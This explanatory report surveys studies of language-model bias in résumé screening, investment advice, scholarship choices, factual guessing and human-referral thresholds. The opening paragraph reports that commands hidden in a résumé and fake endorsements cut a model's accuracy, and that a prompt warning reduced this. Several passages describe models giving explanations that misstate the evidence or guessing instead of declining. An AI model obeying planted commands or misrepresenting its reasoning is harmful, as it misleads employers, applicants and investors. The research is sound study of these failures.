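
A warning in the prompt can help. Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge the evidence and ignore things like prestige, endorsements and instructions hidden in a résumé. A fake endorsement had lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points, and the warning reduced that drop to 2. A planted command to choose a weaker candidate had lowered accuracy by 20.5 points, and the warning eliminated that drop. They did not report whether the warning worked against irrelevant notes.

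### When applicants share a prompt

Whether these effects reach applicants depends on how a product processes their files. If every résumé goes into a new conversation, neither earlier applicants nor an applicant's position in a list can affect the result. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) reports that most systems based on language models judge one person at a time. But these systems have to process the same job description again for every applicant, and they can't compare candidates with one another.

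Du and Liu designed a system that puts many résumés in one prompt. They changed how the model connects the job description with each résumé and how it represents the position of text, since models tend to give less weight to text that is far away. They also developed corrections that don't require further training. The system beat earlier systems on two real recruitment datasets. An employer that rents a model can't make the internal changes, but it can shuffle the résumés several times and combine the rankings.

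The tests on hiring cover short lists, irrelevant notes and recommendation systems of this kind. None of these studies tested whether a run of rejected applicants changes the decision on the next one, or whether a model overlooks the best of 160 résumés. Both are reasonable inferences from other tasks, but the size of the effects could be quite different in hiring. The 15.3% figure for changed answers is not an estimate of how many applicants would get a different decision.

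If conversation history affects hiring decisions, balancing acceptances and rejections may not be enough to remove its influence. In the conversation experiment, three small models judged all the items in sequence, with their own answers left in the conversation. Alternating good and bad items prevented drift over time, but the answers still differed from those in fresh conversations. Starting a new conversation for each applicant removes the influence.

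When researchers showed eight models a text's previous score, seven moved their new score toward it. If a product gives a model an applicant's earlier score when evaluating them again, the new score could make the earlier one look more reliable than it is.

The order of applicants could also create unequal results between groups, though none of these studies tested this. If software lists applicants alphabetically, the same surnames come first for every vacancy, and surnames are related to ethnic origin. If it lists them by application time, people who can apply as soon as a job appears have an advantage.

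A vendor can check for these context effects with paired-input tests that keep the résumé fixed and vary its context. It could run the same application alone, after ten rejections, and at the top and bottom of a long list. The test should include applicants near the threshold, because a test of only very strong and very weak candidates would probably detect very little.

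## Investment advice when the evidence conflicts

Researchers gave a language model four invented arguments about the oil company Diamondback Energy. Two were reasons to expect a 5% rise in the share price, and two were reasons to expect a 5% fall. The model could answer only "buy" or "sell". It chose "buy" and explained that "the net effect is positive", although the four effects add up to zero.

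In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) used ties like this one, with evidence balanced between two sides, to test which investments six models favored. The order of the arguments can also affect a close decision, so the researchers shuffled it in every trial.

### Ties on 427 companies

The companies had all been in the S&P 500 for the past five years, so the models had probably seen a lot of text about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the arguments. Each model decided ten times on each share, and the researchers ran the whole test three times. They then calculated a preference score:

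score = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

Eight buys and two sells give a score of (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A model that always buys scores 1, one that always sells scores −1, and one with no preference should score about 0.

| Model | Technology | Food and household goods | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
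| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Every model preferred the technology sector except Llama, which slightly preferred energy. All six models also sided more often with contrarian arguments (that a price trend will reverse) than with momentum arguments (that it will continue), though the difference was small for Gemini.

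The scores combine a general lean toward buying with a preference for some sectors over others. GPT-4.1 had the weakest lean, but its highest and lowest sector scores were 0.36 apart, compared with 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3. Scores near 1 have little room to differ, which may hide some of DeepSeek-V3's sector preference. Still, for someone choosing between shares, the gap between sectors matters more than the general lean toward buying.

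The lean toward buying isn't obviously a mistake, because shares have usually risen over long periods and the sample left out companies that had done badly enough to drop out of the index. Gemini may also have written more convincing reasons to buy technology shares than to sell them, and the researchers acknowledge that relying on one model for the arguments is a weakness. But the quality of the arguments can't explain the differences between the models, because all six got the same ones.

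Lee and colleagues suspect that the models favor large companies and well-known sectors because the training data contained more text about them, but they didn't test this. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* separately tested Qwen models on about 150 US shares and found that the models' confidence rose with a company's size. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

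### Adding evidence on one side

The researchers then took the shares each model favored most and gave the model more arguments against its preference than for it. When all the arguments opposed the preference, the models almost always changed their advice. When even one argument supported it, they did so much less often. In the published example, a model was given one argument that Halliburton shares were worth 5% more and two that they were worth 5% less. It recommended buying, citing a "net positive outlook", although the combined effect is negative whether the three figures are added or averaged.

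Another test used equal numbers of contrarian and momentum arguments but made the opposing ones stronger. Even when the opposing arguments predicted a 15% change and the others predicted 5%, most models switched in fewer than 60% of trials.

The researchers conclude that models with stronger preferences are less likely to change their decisions when given extra evidence. That is probably true, but their measure exaggerates the effect because it seems to count any decision against the original preference as a change. GPT-4.1 sold technology shares in about 43% of the ties and DeepSeek-V3 in 4%, so they would score "change" rates of about 43% and 4% even if the extra evidence had no effect. A fairer measure would subtract each model's starting rate.

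### Entropy

To see how uncertain the models were, Lee and colleagues calculated the entropy of the two possible answers:

H = −[P(buy) × log₂ P(buy) + P(sell) × log₂ P(sell)]

For an even split, log₂ 0.5 is −1, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the maximum for two answers. For 90% and 10%, the logarithms are about −0.152 and −3.322, so H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47. At 100% and 0%, the entropy is 0.

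The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3, which had strong preferences, with GPT-4.1, which had weak ones. When the evidence was balanced, GPT-4.1's entropy was high and DeepSeek's was very low. When most of the evidence opposed the preference, GPT-4.1's entropy fell and DeepSeek's rose sharply. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek was experiencing cognitive dissonance.

The same pattern could arise if the extra evidence affected both models equally and only their starting probabilities differed. Suppose that on balanced evidence DeepSeek gives "buy" a probability of 0.9 and GPT-4.1 gives it 0.5, and that the extra evidence lowers the log-odds of "buy" by 2.2 in both models. DeepSeek's probability falls to 0.5 and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 1, while GPT-4.1's probability falls to 0.1 and its entropy drops from 1 to 0.47.

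This is a problem for anyone who uses entropy to decide which answers a person should check. Based on these numbers, they would skip DeepSeek's advice when the evidence was tied and flag it for review when the evidence clearly favored selling.

### Repeating the test in 2026

A team with some of the same members repeated the balanced test on the same 427 companies. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested five open models. The overall scores were 0.62 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.58 for Qwen3-8B, 0.10 for a small DeepSeek model, almost exactly 0 for Gemma 4 12B, the newest of the five, and −0.03 for Mistral Small 24B. They did not test any of the leading commercial models.

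Both studies tested Llama and Mistral, and each model's overall score in the second study was lower than its lowest sector score in the first. The second study's new prompt told the models to pick the direction the evidence leaned toward, even if it was mixed, so the scores may depend partly on the wording. A model with an overall score of 0 can also have opposite preferences in different sectors, just as pymetrics' overall figures did not show the gaps in individual positions.

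Park and colleagues also found they could shift a model's lean by adding a constant to a single activation. Setting Qwen3-8B to neutral in this way changed 30% of its decisions. For JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, the advice changed from "buy" to "sell", and the explanations put more weight on the risks, although the evidence was the same.

The lean also affected which evidence the model found. The researchers had Qwen3-8B search the transcripts of companies' earnings calls, choose passages to read and write a short investment memo. The neutral version put 88% more emphasis on possible losses in its searches than the unmodified model did, and 74% more in its memos. Someone who reads only the memo might not realize that the evidence conflicts.

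Changing the prompt is easier than changing an activation, but it may not work as well. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) told older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 to act as rational investors, and the models' answers became only modestly more rational. In Park and colleagues' tests, an instruction to be pessimistic became less effective as the prompt grew from about 550 to 16,000 tokens, while changing the activation remained effective.

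An investor can't use these preferences to predict which way a model will lean on real documents. DeepSeek-V3's score for energy in the balanced test was 0.80, its joint second-highest. But when its successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 3,575 company filings in *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), energy got the most negative scores under nearly every role the researchers assigned it. The energy filings themselves may have been more negative. Real prompts may also include other people's opinions. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models followed fake analyst ratings between 10% and 60% of the time, depending on the model.

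Other tests suggest that newer models vary widely in how much they stick to an initial view. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found, on one measure of confirmation bias, an effect of at least 42 percentage points in two GPT-5.6 models and no detectable effect in Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. In *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5-mini recognized in 95% of cases that new information weakened a conclusion, but gave the right revised answer in only 20%.

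### Who should get the scholarship?

Venugopal (2026) argues in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* that some questions have no answer until someone supplies a criterion. In one example, two students are candidates for a scholarship. One has a grade average of 9.5 out of 10 and moderate financial need, and the other has an average of 8.7 and severe need. The first student should get the scholarship if grades matter most, and the second if need does.

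His argument starts with three things people want from an answer. A correct answer follows from the facts given, an unbiased one doesn't favor an option without a justification in those facts, and a decisive one names an option. If the facts support neither student over the other, naming either one is biased, so no answer can be both decisive and unbiased. A decisive answer also isn't correct in this sense, because neither choice follows from the facts unless one adds a criterion, such as "grades come first". If the model applies a criterion without stating it, the user can't see it or object to it.

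A weighted rule doesn't remove the problem, because even with equal weights, there is more than one way to turn need into a number. Suppose grades and need count equally, moderate need is worth 0.5 and severe need is worth 1. With grades divided by 10, the first student gets (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725 and the second gets (0.87 + 1) / 2 = 0.935. But if the higher-ranked student on each measure gets 1 and the other gets 0, they tie at 0.5.

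The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends mostly on whether they are reasonable. The standard for correctness is very strict. Advice to sell a share after four bad reports and one good one may be sensible, but it doesn't follow logically from them. By this standard, nearly every hiring, lending or investment decision lacks a determined answer, and the argument can't distinguish close calls from easy ones.

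It is also unclear which background knowledge a model may use. Venugopal lets a model use what it knows to answer that Paris is the capital of France. If it may also use the fact that shares usually rise, buying when the evidence is balanced could be justified. Lee and colleagues' scores can't distinguish a preference based on good information from one based on how often a company appeared in the training data.

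The proof also assumes that an unbiased answer can't name either option, but the definition only rules out presenting one as preferable without stating an assumption. A model that openly drew lots would give a decisive answer without claiming that the winner was more deserving. Drawing lots is also a criterion, and many people would object to using it for a scholarship, but they would at least know how the choice was made.

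Venugopal's practical advice still holds despite these objections. A model can prompt the user for the criterion, give a separate answer for each plausible one, or recommend an option and state its assumption. The third approach helps only if the stated assumption is the one that determined the recommendation. The explanation for Diamondback was wrong even though it looked like a calculation.

### A lot of information, or enough

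A model can decline a question for lack of information only if it detects that something important is missing. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, tested this in October with 15 scoring systems that doctors use, one of which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. That system gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A score of two or more means high risk.

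An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so no other fact can change the result. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes has one point, and if their age and stroke history are unknown, the total could be anything from 1 to 4. Doctors can therefore classify the first patient but not the second, even though they know more of the relevant facts about the second.

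The researchers gave five models pairs of such cases, one settled and one not, and asked which was settled. They then added one relevant fact to either case without changing the right answer. The table shows how often each model chose wrongly with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Nothing added | Fact added to the unsettled case | Fact added to the settled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
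| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0% | 24.2% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 23.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 20.0% | 29.2% | 10.8% |

The models tended to pick whichever case had the extra fact, as if that fact were enough to settle it. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 34% of the original pairs and in 53% after a fact was added to the unsettled case, slightly worse than guessing. Irrelevant text of the same length had the opposite effect when reasoning was off and little effect when it was on, so length alone doesn't explain the result. For GPT-5.5, the last two columns differ by only six errors against two in 120 pairs, which could be chance.

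The models had to choose between two cases, so the study doesn't show how often they would decline to judge a case presented alone. But the same error would be easy to miss in hiring, because a long, detailed application might look sufficient even if it omits the license the job requires.

### Guessing instead of declining

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines or answers only in part. In autumn 2026 this rate varied widely among the leading models. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows a rate of 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, while its scores for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of more than half.

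The most accurate model can still often give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly. It therefore gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right (12 of 21). Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

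A user therefore can't tell from the rate alone how often to expect a wrong answer. A hypothetical model that answered 40% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 4% would answer only 2.4% wrongly, but it would give no correct answer to 60%. The test also covers only factual questions. A model that declines to answer when it lacks a date may still pick one of two equally good applicants without indicating that they are equal.

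### When to pass a case to a person

A system that abstains usually relies on a referral threshold, passing a case to a person when the model's probability for its answer falls below a set level. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

Suppose a calibrated model makes 1,000 decisions. Its confidence is 98% for 700 of them, 85% for 200 and 60% for 100, so it should make about 14 + 30 + 40 = 84 errors. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each case referred to them and get 15% of these cases wrong.

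| Refer if the probability is below | Cases referred | Expected errors | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 84 | 0 hours |
| 80% | 100 | 59 | 17 hours |
| 90% | 300 | 59 | 50 hours |

The higher threshold triples the work without preventing any errors, because the reviewers are no better than the model on the additional 200 cases.

The best threshold also depends on the costs of reviews and mistakes. If a review costs €20 and a wrong decision costs €400, referral saves money on average when the model's chance of error exceeds the reviewers' by more than 20 / 400, or 5 percentage points. These reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, so referral is worthwhile when the model has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

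Calibration is hard to check in hiring and lending. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Similarly, an employer doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. A model can also be calibrated on average but not for every group. If it assigns 90% confidence to every decision and is right for 92% of 900 applicants and 72% of another 100, its average accuracy is exactly 90%, but the smaller group's error rate is more than three times the larger group's.

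When the criterion is missing, there may be no right answer to calibrate against. A model that gives one student a probability of 0.95 will pass any threshold below that, even though the facts don't settle which student should get the scholarship. An organization could instead run each case under every criterion it considers reasonable, such as putting grades first or putting need first, and refer the case if the answers differ. The scholarship case would then be referred whatever probability the model gave.

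Some evidence supports human supervision in investing. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, found that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity could beat the market with guidance and supervision, but that financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information often spoiled their recommendations. This doesn't show that a threshold would pick out the right cases, or that reviewers would do as well with job or loan applications. The fraud analysts in the Feedzai study became more confident when they saw explanations of a model's scores, but their decisions didn't improve.

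A lender could test its own threshold by also sending reviewers a random sample of the cases the model decided with high confidence, without showing them its answers. If the reviewers found mistakes as often in that sample as in the referred cases, the threshold would not be picking out the cases where the model is more likely to be wrong.
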